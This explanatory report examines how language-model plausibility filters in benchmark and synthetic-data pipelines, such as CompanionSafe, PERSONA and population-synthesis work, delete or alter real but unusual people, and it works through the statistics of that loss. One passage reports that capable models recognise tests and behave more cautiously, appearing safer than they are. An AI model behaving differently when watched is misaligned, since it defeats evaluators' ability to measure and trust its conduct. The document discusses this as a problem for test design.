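# Language model plausibility filters and the loss of unusual real people from data

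## What plausibility filters are and where they are used

A plausibility filter is a step in data preparation that uses a rule or a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to decide whether a profile, record or scenario could be real. It drops, replaces or alters any that fail. AI developers mostly run these filters on profiles and scenarios they have generated themselves, while statistical offices run similar checks on the forms that real people fill in. Both want to remove errors, but an unusual person can look like an error in a table.

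The safety benchmark *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) contains a clear example. It tests how chatbots that play a friend or a romantic partner treat their users. To create those users, the researchers listed 23 attributes, including age, occupation, mood, relationship status and financial condition, with 170 possible values in all. For each of 13 kinds of harm, they selected the relevant attributes and combined their values in every possible way, which gave 39,000 candidate people. They then asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether each set of attributes could describe one person in the real world. The model returned a sentence or two of analysis and either a 1, which kept the candidate, or a 0, which deleted it. This step removed 18,275 candidates, or 47%, and left 20,725.

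Many of the 18,275 combinations removed may have been impossible, since crossing every value with every other produces cases such as divorced schoolchildren. Liao and colleagues gave the model a married school-age child as an example of a combination that should score 0. But the totals don't separate the impossible combinations from the unusual ones. Even the example could describe a real person, because several countries let sixteen-year-olds marry and some sixteen-year-old spouses are still at school.

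### Models, personas and judges

In pre-training, a language model learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. A model with no further training simply continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a strong pre-trained model that received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then drifted on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Further training, called post-training, teaches the model to answer questions. The text that a user or program sends to the model is called the prompt. When a developer's prompt asks whether a nineteen-year-old widower could exist, the model's answer normally comes from patterns in the text it learned from, as modified by post-training, and not from census data.

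A persona is a structured or written description of a person that a developer gives a language model to play or answer for. *CompanionSafe* turns the surviving attribute combinations into short paragraphs of the form "You are a young adult who works as a nurse or care worker". Researchers use personas to populate simulated societies, answer surveys in place of respondents and stand in for customers in product tests (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Chameleon's Limit*). *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a bank of 743,010 invented adults, each with an age, occupation, education, native language, hobbies and way of writing to chatbots.

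Personas are one form of synthetic data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as artificially generated data, such as text or images, that developers sometimes use to train models, for instance when other data is scarce. Another form is the synthetic table. A generator learns the statistical patterns in a real table, such as one of patients or borrowers, and produces new rows that resemble the originals but don't describe real people. This is useful to hospitals and banks because privacy law restricts what they can do with the real rows.

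An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or classifies data or other models' outputs. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) expresses this as R = P(X, C), where P is the model, X is the material to judge, C is the context of the evaluation (such as the instructions), and R is the verdict (a score, label, ranking or written reason). The same model can be lenient or harsh depending on C. Most people encounter LLM judges as graders of chatbot answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following an earlier survey, lists building datasets as a separate use. A plausibility filter that runs on a language model falls under this use because its verdict decides whether a row stays in the data.

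### Where the filtered data goes

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of the training for it uses example dialogues, which show a model what a good reply looks like, and preference pairs, in which an annotator marks the better of two answers to a question. Developers use many of these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They assume that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

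Every preference pair starts with a question, and developers already write some of these questions on behalf of personas. If a filter deletes a persona, its questions are never written, and no pair records what a good answer to such a person would have been. An early example of the use of personas, *PERSONA* (2024), built a population for alignment research from US census microdata and used GPT-4 to remove inconsistent members.

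An evaluation benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method. Many recent benchmarks include simulated users, language models that play, for example, a customer, a patient or a lonely teenager while another model responds. For *CompanionSafe*, Liao and colleagues drew 100 surviving personas for each kind of harm, 1,300 in total, and wrote a matching companion character and a scenario for each. One model played the persona and pressed for the harmful behaviour over one, three, five or seven turns. The model under test played the companion without seeing what the test was about. An LLM judge then labelled the dialogue safe or unsafe.

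Liao and colleagues also cut each unsafe dialogue at the first harmful reply and used the pieces to train a guard model, a smaller system that monitors conversations for harm. A person whom GPT-4o rejected earlier is therefore missing from both the benchmark and the guard model's training examples.

### Profiles, records and scenarios

Invented profiles like these are the clearest example of what a plausibility filter screens. Deleting one harms no particular person, because it doesn't describe anyone real. But deletions could reduce the data's coverage. If a filter removes every profile with some unusual circumstance, no profile is left to represent the people who share it.

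When a record comes from a real person who answered a questionnaire or visited a clinic, a filter that removes the record removes that person's data. Official statisticians call the checking of such records data editing. In its quality guidelines, Statistics Canada describes data editing as using checks to find missing, invalid or inconsistent entries and to identify records that may be in error. It also warns staff not to underestimate how far editing can fit reported data to "implicit models" in the checks. For example, if the checks assume that farmers are men, the edited data could show only male farmers.

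Filters also screen texts and scenarios. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a study of how AI agents behave when left to act, used an LLM judge to pass or fail each test scenario on realism and four other criteria, and kept only scenarios that passed all five. *CultureConverse* (2026) uses a stricter filter for simulated conversations in East and Southeast Asia. The prompt tells the judge to act as a sceptical local who gives no benefit of the doubt, and the first item on its checklist is whether the persona's situation matches their age, gender, occupation and social role. A realistic conversation could fail this check because the person in it is unusual.

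Some filters change implausible material instead of deleting it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) is a tool in which one model stages test situations for another. A classifier checks each of the staging model's moves and sends back any that are too implausible, to be rewritten before they reach the tested model. An odd detail then becomes an ordinary one, but the number of test cases stays the same, so the loss is harder to notice than a deletion.

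### True, possible and typical

A survey record might describe a 24-year-old widow with two children who works as a crane operator. The record is true if a woman with those attributes filled in the form and nobody garbled her answers afterwards, which can only be checked with her or against another document about her. It is possible, or plausible, if a real person could have all of those attributes. It is typical if it is close to what is usual for a group, and this record is clearly not typical of 24-year-old women.

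People easily confuse these three judgements because they agree for most records, but they don't always agree. If a clerk types 34 for a man of 43, the record will usually still look ordinary, and no plausibility filter will find the error. The young crane operator's record is untypical but may be accurate. An impossible record must contain an error, but being untypical doesn't prove that a record is wrong, although it may well justify a second look.

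The statistician Sander Scholtus, writing about automatic editing, distinguishes hard edits from soft ones. A hard edit is a rule that is true by definition, such as a firm's profit equalling its turnover minus its costs, so any record that fails it contains an error. A soft edit is a rule that usually holds, such as profit staying below 60% of turnover, so a record that fails it is suspicious but occasionally correct. Scholtus complains that the existing software treated every edit as hard, so offices had to either leave out the soft edits and miss errors, or use them and mark correct values as wrong.

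An invented persona can't be true or false, because it doesn't describe a real person. A filter can still judge whether the persona is possible or typical, and developers' instructions differ a good deal in how well they separate the two. Liao and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep uncommon and complex cases and to reject only contradictions and the almost impossible. Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026), who needed profiles of travellers for *Behavior2Trip*, gave GPT-4.1 a list that mixes both standards. In that list, a surgeon with only primary schooling is unreasonable, an 18-year-old who is married with children is uncommon, and a single, childless 60-year-old may need justification. The model had to give a single true-or-false verdict on whether the persona was reasonable, so it could not mark one as possible but unusual. Inoshita and Harada (2025), in *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation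 Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models*, had their filter label each persona natural, rare but plausible, or implausible, and they kept the first two groups.

The wording of a prompt shows what the developers wanted, but the model's verdicts may differ. A model may reject cases that are merely uncommon even when told not to, or accept them when the prompt invites rejection.

### Why developers filter

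There are good reasons to filter. A program that draws an age from one list and a job from another will eventually produce a five-year-old accountant, and a chatbot test that includes that user measures nothing useful. Xiao and colleagues combined attributes this way on purpose, because they wanted intersecting and sometimes non-typical individuals, but they still had to screen the results. They reviewed 2,000 combinations by hand and excluded 856 as incomplete or inconsistent.

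Generators that learn from real tables have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a generator can match a table's overall statistics and still produce a negative age or a child marked as married, because the statistics don't capture what an age or a marriage is. The survey gives these two examples together, but a negative age is wrong by definition, while whether a married child is wrong depends on the child's age and the country.

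Real data also contains errors. Statistics Netherlands lists respondents who report in euros when the form asks for thousands of euros, people who answer for themselves when the question is about the household, and typists who read a 1 as a 7. Some respondents also answer as a joke or click through without reading. Statistics Netherlands adds that checking can mistake correct values for errors.

Developers of alignment tests also filter for plausibility because many capable models recognise when they are being tested and may then behave more cautiously than they would in use, which can make them look safer than they are. Anthropic built its classifier to address this problem. The classifier has to remove clumsy staging but keep unusual authority, access to secrets and contradictory goals, which can reveal a test but are often what it is about. Anthropic concedes that the boundary is not always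 clear. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which used human reviewers to screen its scenarios for realism, calls edge cases essential to alignment evaluation but acknowledges that they naturally score lower on plausibility.

### The question and the evidence that bears on it

Do plausibility filters also remove real but unusual people? If so, how many, and how does the loss affect the models that developers train and test on the remaining data? An invented example shows why this is hard to see from the outside. Suppose a survey of 100,000 people contains 10 widows under 25 and 6,000 older ones, and errors in the age field move 1 in 600 of the older widows into the younger group. The table now shows 20 young widows, half of them mistakes. Filtering out all 20 is defensible, but it causes 10 false rejections, meaning removals of records that describe real or possible people. The filter's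 false rejection rate, the share of genuine records it removes, is about 0.01% for the whole survey but 100% among young widows.

The direct way to measure this is to run records known to be genuine through a filter and count the rejections in each group. Few researchers have done so. The method doesn't work unchanged for invented profiles, because there are no genuine records to compare them against. Researchers have to check instead whether the census or another source contains people with the rejected combination of traits.

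Most of the remaining evidence is indirect. Published prompts and rejection counts show what developers asked for and how much they threw away. Experiments on how language models judge what is possible and what is typical show which errors a filter is likely to make, though a model can behave differently inside a real pipeline. Statistical offices have records of errors in their own checks, mostly errors made by rules and human clerks. Training experiments can show what happens to a model when its data loses rare cases, for whatever reason. Each of these supports only part of the claim that filters remove real people and so change how models treat them. For instance, a census table might show that 4,000 living people have a rejected combination of traits, but not whether their absence from the data changed how any chatbot treats them.

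## Rare combinations and impossible ones

Transport planners dealt with people missing from their data long before AI developers did. To forecast traffic, they simulate each resident of a city, who needs an age, a job, a household and perhaps a car. No public source gives all of this for everyone. A census usually publishes totals for one or two attributes at a time, while travel surveys record many attributes per person but typically reach only 1 to 5% of residents. Planners therefore use the survey to build an artificial population, which they call population synthesis. They have to decide which combinations of attributes to include even though nobody in the survey has them.

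### Two kinds of zero

Survey responses can be arranged in a table with one cell for every possible combination of answers, showing how many respondents gave that combination. Most cells contain a zero. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (Garrido, Borysov and colleagues, 2019) explains the zeros with three sets. X contains every combination that the attributes allow on paper, X_p the combinations that people in the population have, and X_s those that appear in the survey. A sampling zero is in X_p but not in X_s, so somebody has the combination but the survey didn't reach them. A structural zero is in X but not in X_p, and is supposed to be a combination that can't occur, such as a small child with a driving licence.

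That second definition groups impossible combinations with possible ones that nobody happens to have. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that "impossible" sometimes only means very unlikely. Their example is the common assumption that children under 15 have no income, which simplifies the model but is false for child actors.

Empty cells are very common even in large datasets. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (Jackson, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) uses a stand-in for the English School Census that the UK's Office for National Statistics built from public tables. It describes 8,190,870 pupils by area, ethnicity, sex, age and language. These attributes allow 3,468,640 combinations, and 90% of the cells are empty even though the average is more than two pupils per cell. According to Jackson and colleagues, none of the empty cells is a structural zero,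 so about 3.1 million of them describe pupils who could exist. Another 119,917 cells contain exactly one pupil. If one of those pupils had moved abroad before the count, that cell would also be empty, and the table would not show that such a pupil was possible.

### Why a sample lacks so many people's combinations

The clearest measurement of sampling zeros comes from South Korea. In *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, Kim and Bansal (2022) pooled the national travel surveys of 2010, 2016 and 2021, which gave them 1,066,319 people with 13 attributes each, including age group, household income, type of home, kind of work and usual means of travel. They treated these records as a complete population, drew 5% of them at random and checked what the sample contained. (A later paper on the same data gives the total as 1,006,391, which looks like a misprint,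 because its 5% sample of 53,315 people fits the larger total.)

The full data held 264,005 different combinations, and the sample held 30,837 (11.7%) of them. The sampled combinations covered 56.4% of the people in the full data. The other 43.6%, about 465,000 people, had a combination that nobody in the sample shared. In *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, Tang, Lu and Feng (2025) drew a separate 5% sample from the same records and got almost identical figures, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual sample.

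Over two-fifths of a population can have a rare combination because there are so many combinations. Multiplying the number of categories in each of the 13 attributes gives about 197 million, for roughly one million people. A few combinations have many people, but most of those that occur have very few. The 233,168 combinations missing from the sample belonged to about two people each on average, compared with about 20 each for the combinations in the sample. A 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing a combination that one person has, and a 90% chance of missing one that two people share. If 100 people share it, the chance drops to 0.6%.

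People with rare combinations of attributes can seem ordinary to their neighbours. A 52-year-old saleswoman who lives with four relatives in a single-family house, works six days a week and cycles to work after the rush hour could easily be the only such person in the data.

The gap shrinks with fewer attributes. *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq, 2026) used a Montreal survey of 162,588 people and only seven attributes. A 1% sample held 628 of the 4,282 combinations (14.7%), but those combinations covered 78.2% of the people. Persona designers tend to add attributes, and each one makes an exact match less likely. The lack of a match on file for a detailed persona is therefore weak evidence that the persona is impossible.

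### Feasibility and diversity

The simplest way to build a synthetic population is to copy survey respondents, giving more weight to those from groups the survey undercounted. This can't produce anyone whose combination of traits is missing from the sample, a limitation that *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026) calls the zero-cell problem. Planners therefore turned to generative models like those behind synthetic tables, which can produce new combinations. These include impossible combinations as well as the ones planners want, called sampling zeros, which exist in the real population but not in the sample.

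Kim and Bansal score the output with two measures:

Precision = (1/M) Σ 1[gⱼ ∈ H]

Recall = (1/N) Σ 1[hᵢ ∈ G]

Here M is the number of generated people and N is the number of people in the reference data. G is the set of combinations the generator produced, and H is the set of combinations in the reference data. The j-th generated person has combination gⱼ, the i-th person in the reference data has combination hᵢ, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of generated people whose combination occurs in the reference data, which planners interpret as feasibility. Recall is the share of people in the reference data whose combination the generator produced at least once, which planners interpret as diversity. Copying the 5% sample gives 100% precision and 56.4% recall.

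Lim, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this task in *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*. They rewrote each Korean record as a string of short sentences, one per attribute, and used the 5% sample to fine-tune (train further) a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They tried putting the attributes in random order and in an order based on a Bayesian network. The network is a diagram of which attributes depend on which, so the model would, for instance, generate a person's age before whether they had a driving licence. They also gave GPT-4o example records in its prompt, without fine-tuning it.

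For comparison, they ran two older kinds of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild the record from them. A Wasserstein generative adversarial network (WGAN) trains one network to generate records and a second to distinguish them from real ones. The table also includes results on the same data from Kim and Bansal and from Tang and colleagues, whose diffusion model turns random noise into records. Each row except the copied sample describes about a million generated people.

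| Generator | Study | Feasibility (precision) | Diversity (recall) | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 5% sample | Lim and colleagues | 100.0% | 56.4% | 30,837 |
| VAE | Lim and colleagues | 73.6% | 81.5% | 331,747 |
| WGAN | Lim and colleagues | 81.4% | 80.8% | 263,925 |
| GPT-4o with examples | Lim and colleagues | 84.6% | 50.2% | 40,666 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned, random order | Lim and colleagues | 90.8% | 80.3% | 180,504 |
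| GPT-2, fine-tuned, network order | Lim and colleagues | 95.3% | 76.0% | 120,541 |
| WGAN | Kim and Bansal | 79.7% | 80.2% | 279,336 |
| WGAN with distance penalty | Kim and Bansal | 89.0% | 74.7% | 155,586 |
| Diffusion model | Tang and colleagues | 81.1% | 83.8% | 288,862 |

The best fine-tuned model reached about 95% feasibility, compared with roughly 80% for the older generators, but lost a few points of diversity. GPT-4o did much worse on diversity. The million people it generated had only 40,666 distinct combinations, which covered less of the population than a plain copy of the sample would have. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to converge on the most probable combinations. GPT-4o also screened the personas for *CompanionSafe*. The diversity result is a reason to check how well it filters, but doesn't prove that it filters badly, because inventing typical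 people is a different task from rejecting unusual ones.

Some of the gain in feasibility comes from producing fewer rare people. Lim and colleagues found that lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words, raised precision and cut recall. Longer training on the sample had the same effect.

Kim and Bansal's distance penalty comes closest to a plausibility filter. During training, it penalises the generator for producing people who are far from everyone in the sample, on the assumption that impossible people lie further out than people the survey missed (sampling zeros). This was true on average, but the two groups overlapped. Precision rose by 9.3 percentage points and recall fell by 5.5. The fall in recall corresponds to about 59,000 people in the data whose combinations dropped out of the generated population. Kim and Bansal acknowledge that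 the penalty can remove sampling zeros by mistake.

The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. Abbasi and colleagues changed a WGAN's training in three ways, each rewarding it for producing varied people. Feasibility rose from 89.8% to between 91.9% and 93.5%, and the share of missing real combinations the generator recovered rose from 60.0% to between 63.7% and 70.6%. This was an easier test than the Korean one, with seven attributes instead of 13. Even so, the best version failed to produce 29% of the missing combinations.

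*Enhancing Diversity and Feasibility* (2026) presents a method that learns from several data sources jointly. *A Generative Framework for the Creation of Multi-Attribute Geographically-Explicit Synthetic Population* (2026) avoids VAEs and adversarial networks because they favour the most common combinations in an area and may ignore rare ones. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) had two language models generate answers to a US health survey without seeing any examples, then used a standard method to fit those answers to local totals. Accuracy varied by variable and place, and the fitting made some variables more accurate and others less.

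### "Infeasible" means absent from the reference data

Researchers have no list of possible people, so they compute all the feasibility scores above by checking whether each combination appears in their reference data. If it doesn't, they count the generated person as infeasible, even if somebody in Seoul fits the description exactly.

Garrido and colleagues' experiment shows how much a technical definition of "impossible" can differ from the ordinary one. They used the Danish National Travel Survey, with 30,349 people for training and 14,054 for testing, and counted a generated combination as a structural zero if it appeared in neither group. Their simplest test had two attributes, the municipalities where a person's travel began and ended. For every sampling zero that the WGAN recovered, it produced about 20 structural zeros. But people can travel between practically any two Danish municipalities,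 so most of these structural zeros must have been possible journeys that none of the some 44,000 respondents made. With seven attributes, the ratio rose to about 140 to one.

The Korean reference data are much larger, which reduces the problem. Lim and colleagues assume that the data lack very few real combinations, but a million records cover only about 2% of South Korea's population. Tang and colleagues expect the million records to relate to the whole country much as the small sample relates to the million records. If they are right, many Koreans have combinations that the reference data lack, and some of the generated people counted as infeasible match these real people, though nobody has measured how many.

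The generators' output is therefore probably more feasible than their scores suggest. A developer who picks the generator with the highest precision is also partly choosing the one that best avoids real people the survey missed. Errors in the reference data inflate the scores instead, because a single mistyped record is enough to make an impossible combination count as feasible.

Researchers' examples of impossible combinations can also mislead. Abbasi and colleagues define structural zeros as logically impossible combinations and give a young person in full retirement as an example, but a 24-year-old soldier with a severe injury may well be fully retired. Their experiment counts a combination as feasible if it appears at least once in a survey of about 4% of the region's residents, so it tests whether the survey found such a person rather than whether one could exist.

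### What a filter does to the proportions

A filter that rejects some combinations more often than others changes the make-up of the data in a predictable way. The mathematics comes from rejection sampling, a standard technique that the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes. A program draws values from one distribution and keeps each with a probability that depends on the value, so the kept values follow a new distribution. For a filter on people, that distribution is

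p'(x) = p(x)a(x) / Σ p(x)a(x)

where p(x) is the share of the original data with combination x, a(x) is the chance that the filter accepts x, and p'(x) is the share of the filtered data with x. The sum runs over all combinations and equals the share of records that the filter keeps overall, which was 0.53 in *CompanionSafe*.

Suppose young widows make up 1% of a set of personas, and a filter accepts 30% of them and 90% of everyone else. The filter keeps 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.894 of the data. The widows' share falls from 1% to 0.003 / 0.894, or about 0.34%. Running the same filter again would apply the same acceptance rates a second time.

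The overall rejection rate is a poor measure of this distortion. If a filter rejects 90% of every group, each group's share stays the same, and the developer can make up the loss by generating more personas. But a filter that rejects only 1% of the data could delete one small group completely, and generating more personas doesn't help once a(x) is zero for that group.

Another difficulty is that some real records are wrong. Suppose a file has 100,000 records, of which 1,000 are corrupt and 1,980 are genuine but unusual. A filter that removes 90% of the corrupt records, 30% of the unusual ones and none of the rest would delete 900 corrupt records and 594 genuine records of unusual people.

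This filter removes only 0.6% of the 99,000 genuine records and cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. However, 40% of the records it deletes belong to real people, a share that high because unusual people outnumber corrupt records two to one. An unusual person has a 30% chance of being deleted. The loss may hardly matter for an estimate of average income, but a study of unusual people would lose nearly a third of its subjects.

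Keeping every record can be just as misleading. Suppose a survey contains 10 people in their nineties who still work, and 100 workers in their forties whose ages a typist entered with a 9 instead of a 4. The file then lists 110 working nonagenarians, 91% of them false. If the real ones earn $12,000 a year and the workers in their forties earn $40,000, the group's average income is about $37,500, roughly three times the true figure. Deleting all 110 records would remove the false average, but it would also suggest that nobody in their nineties works. Errors like this have created whole groups of non-existent people in real censuses.

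Making the filter more or less strict doesn't solve this. In the formula, a(x) depends only on what the record contains, so two records with identical entries have the same chance of acceptance, even if one is true and the other contains a typing error. If the filter keeps half of the 110, it will keep about 5 real people and 50 errors, and the proportion of errors stays the same. Telling the real people from the errors requires an outside check or another entry in the record that doesn't fit, such as a six-year-old daughter.

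## How language models screen synthetic people

Developers who invent personas have no records to check them against, so they usually have a language model judge them. Published pipelines differ in where the attribute combinations come from, what the model has to decide and what happens to rejected personas, so a rejection count is hard to interpret without those details.

### Screening census respondents

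*PERSONA* starts closest to real people because its developers built profiles from census microdata, which contain individual respondents' answers. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of these profiles, and the developers drew replacements. The finished set has 1,586 personas, so GPT-4 rejected about 150 profiles if the 8.5% is a share of all the profiles drawn to produce that set.

It is unclear who those 150 were. A finished persona has up to 33 attributes, and many don't come from the census. The developers drew personality scores from published probabilities, picked quirks and mannerisms from a list they wrote, and had GPT-4 fill in open-ended parts such as lifestyle. The paper's flow chart puts the consistency check right after the census draw, before these additions, but its written list of steps puts the check last. The paper also doesn't state outright that all the census attributes in a profile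 came from the same respondent.

If the flow chart is right and each profile began as one respondent's row, every profile GPT-4 rejected was either a real person or a survey error. If the written list is right, GPT-4 may have rejected profiles that mixed real and invented details, such as a respondent's real job and income with an invented lifestyle. The paper includes neither the filter's prompt nor any rejected profile, so readers can't tell from it which description is right, although the released data and code might show this.

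The paper prints two finished profiles. One is a married 73-year-old woman from the Philippines, a retired manager with an income of $178,900. She has no children under 18 at home but lives with younger relatives, which would fit a woman raising her grandchildren. The other is a ten-year-old in third grade whose employment status is "unemployed", a term that in official statistics applies only to people looking for work. The pipeline therefore kept at least one fairly unusual person, and it also kept, or later added, what looks like an error.

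### Crossing everything with everything

Liao and colleagues used synthetic candidates rather than real people, and GPT-4o shaped the list of candidates before it filtered any of them. For each kind of harm, they first prompted it to choose up to four attributes from a supplied list and up to four values of each, favouring values that would help draw out the harmful behaviour. If the model left "widowed" out of the relationship statuses for one kind of harm, the candidates for that harm included no widowed people, and this exclusion isn't reflected in the 18,275 rejections.

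The filter prompt that followed instructs GPT-4o to consider demographics, psychological state and social circumstances, and to judge only from the labels provided. It also includes an explicit rule: "Do not reject a persona merely because an attribute combination is statistically uncommon". One example of a persona to keep is an older teacher who is separated, has unstable housing and has no one to rely on. All the examples of personas to reject are school-age children, such as one who is retired and another who works as a physician.

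In one of those examples, the prompt tells the model to reject a school-age child whose main source of stress is marital conflict. Liao and colleagues presumably meant conflict in the child's own marriage, since their list has a separate entry for trouble in the family. But the description also fits a child whose parents fight every night, and such children are common.

Even a perfect filter could remove close to 47% of combinations, so that rate alone doesn't show that a filter is overzealous. For example, four ages from the *CompanionSafe* list (school age, adolescent, young adult and adult), four relationship statuses (never married, married, divorced and widowed) and four sources of emotional support (nobody, a spouse or partner, friends, and other family) make 64 combinations, 16 of which describe school-age children. Going by the prompt's examples, only three of those 16 can stay: the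 never-married child who relies on nobody, on friends or on other family. The filter should therefore remove 13 of the 64 combinations, or 20%.

If the filter treats adolescents the same way, it removes 26 combinations, or 41%. Most of the extra 13 are teenagers who are married, divorced or widowed, but one is a never-married teenager whose main support is a partner. Many fifteen-year-olds with a boyfriend or girlfriend fit that description. The number of rejections alone doesn't show whether the filter removed that combination.

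Human screeners working on a similar mixture removed almost as much. Annotators for Xiao and colleagues independently screened each of 2,000 random profiles, settled disagreements by discussion, and excluded 43%. They removed children with a spouse, people too young for their education or job, and veterans of the wrong age. They deliberately kept "non-stereotypical but attested" combinations, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant.

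The 43% includes some profiles that were only incomplete, and the attributes differ from those in *CompanionSafe*, so the two rates match only roughly. The result still shows that people who are trying to keep unusual profiles can throw out two in five when a program has combined the attributes blindly. "Attested" is a better standard than "typical" because it depends on whether such people are known to exist. However, the paper doesn't explain what evidence the annotators used, and a bad-tempered accountant is an easier case than a widowed teenager would have been.

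The right removal rate depends on where the profiles come from. Combining attributes without checking whether they fit together produces many impossible people, so a good filter has to remove many profiles. Rows copied from real respondents should contain hardly any impossible people, apart from survey errors. If GPT-4 was judging intact census rows in *PERSONA*, its 8.5% removal rate would be more worrying than the 47% in *CompanionSafe*.

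### Labels, bans and caps

Some developers give the model more options than yes or no. Inoshita and Harada's system, which writes emotional messages in the voices of invented Japanese people, had a filter with the middle label "rare but plausible". That label might well reduce false rejections, but testing this would require running the same personas through both a three-label prompt and a yes-or-no prompt.

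The middle label also protects only the personas that reach the model. Inoshita and Harada draw an age, gender, job and personality type, using probabilities based on real statistics. They apply a whitelist of permitted combinations before they draw the gender and job, and the language model then checks the finished combination. Their example of an excluded case, a lawyer in elementary school, is harmless to exclude. But a whitelist also excludes any combination its writers didn't think of, which a list of forbidden combinations would let through.

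A persona that passes the first check then receives seven more attributes, including education, religion, family structure and income, and goes through a second model check. The probabilities for these attributes depend on age or occupation, and the elderly tend to get incomes typical of pensioners. If the table sets the probability of a high income to zero after age 70, the system never produces a rich 80-year-old for the model to label "rare but plausible".

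*ProfileFoundry* (2026), a generator of fictional people for testing AI agents, has different rules for impossible and rare people. Hard gates delete contradictions, while unlikely but plausible people, such as an 18-year-old graduate, stay in at a low weight. But the validator also blocks "unsupported" combinations. If that means combinations absent from the reference tables, the gates would remove some of the sampling zeros described earlier, people who exist but whom the data missed. *ProfileFoundry* warns that its links between education, occupation and salary can encode socioeconomic stereotypes, and advises users to audit the output by group.

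Another method is to limit the number of rare people in advance. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) tested how language models answer a questionnaire on abortion stigma when they play different women. They built 627 personas to match the women in an earlier clinic study, which had published totals for each attribute but not how the attributes combined. Assigning attributes at random would have given some teenagers the histories of much older women, so the researchers wrote rules for ages 15 to 18.

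Under the rules, none of the 35 teenagers in the set could have a college degree or have had an abortion five or more years earlier. At most seven could have some college education, at most two could have had two or more births, and at most one could have had two or more previous abortions. In the clinic study, 34% of all the women had two or more previous abortions, so unrestricted random assignment would have given about 12 of the 35 teenagers that history instead of at most one.

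A large reduction makes sense because teenagers have had less time for any of this to happen, but how large it should be is harder to say. Sharma and colleagues note that population statistics on these combinations are limited. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, review the edge cases and used its review to set what they call conservative caps, though they made the final decisions themselves. The cap of one is therefore based on judgement rather than a count of real teenagers.

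A cap at least keeps a rare group from disappearing, but one persona then has to represent every teenager with that history, so her religion or education will look like a feature of the whole group. The bans are stricter. An 18-year-old who had an abortion at 13 breaks the rule on timing, although she could exist. *ProfileFoundry*'s 18-year-old graduate would also break the rule on education, if "graduate" means a college graduate.

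### Adjusting people until they look real

*Amalgam* (Kapenekakis, Thomsen and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model change synthetic people instead of rejecting them. The system makes synthetic hospital patients, households and students for uses such as testing software. A statistical model first learns how values go together in a real table and draws a few starting values, such as an age and a sex. A program then finds the real records most similar to that draw. Finally, a language model writes the full record, and its instructions include "If a value would cause an unrealistic patient, adjust it slightly for realism". The household and student prompts contain the same line with a different noun.

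Suppose the statistical model draws a 31-year-old who needs a hip replacement, because the real table included a few such patients. The language model might change the age to 61. The synthetic table would still have its full number of patients, but it would have lost the young one, and nothing in the new record would show that the age was changed. The statistical model is meant to preserve the proportions in the real data, and each such adjustment works against that. Kapenekakis and colleagues don't report how often the language model adjusted a value.

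They also used a language model to score the finished records for realism from 1 to 5. They used the score to compare methods, not to delete records. The program shows the scoring model several real records similar to the one it is judging. Each value that two records share adds 1/p to their similarity, where p is the fraction of real records with that value. A value that half the patients have adds 2, while one that only 1% have adds 100. The scoring model therefore tends to compare a patient who has a rare characteristic with real patients who have it too, which helps unusual people.

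Real records went through the same test, which makes this one of the few cases where a model judged the realism of people known to be real. Averaged over four datasets, the real records scored 4.4, *Amalgam*'s scored 3.8 and those of an older statistical method scored 3.3. Scores range from 1 to 5, so an average of 4.4 means that at least 15% (0.6/4) of the real records scored below 5, counting each dataset equally. The paper's abstract gives 4.7 for real data instead of 4.4, which would lower that minimum to 7.5%.

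A developer who used this score as a filter and required a 5 would delete all of those real records. A lower cut-off would delete fewer. The paper doesn't show whether the low scorers were unusual people, records with errors or ordinary patients whom the model scored too low. The scoring model, Qwen3 8B, is small, and a stronger model might score more accurately.

Some developers instruct the model to make personas consistent as it writes them, so that none need to be rejected or repaired later. *PersonaFactory* prompts the generator to derive each persona's way of typing from their age, education, native language and ease with technology. A generator following that prompt will rarely write an 80-year-old who types like a teenager. Counting rejected personas would not reveal this loss, because such personas are never written in the first place.

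### Filters on large persona sets

Developers increasingly take personas from a public collection instead of making their own, so they inherit its makers' filtering. *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive, with 1,290 attributes. The public can download a "quality-filtered" set of about a million, roughly one record in 8,300. About 600,000 of these draw on data from real people, and the rest are synthetic. The MatrAIx project page lists the full collection as private, so outsiders can't compare the two sets to see who is missing from the public one.

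The chip maker NVIDIA has about 53 million personas covering seven countries. According to *Inside Nemotron-Personas*, the company uses them to generate training data for its Nemotron language models, including examples of refusing unsafe requests. *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) describes the 6 million American personas as validated against census distributions. NVIDIA builds them with a statistical model of the population, a language model and an "ever-expanding set of validators". It designed the set to represent groups such as older and rural people better than earlier collections did, so filtering is only one influence on who ends up in the data.

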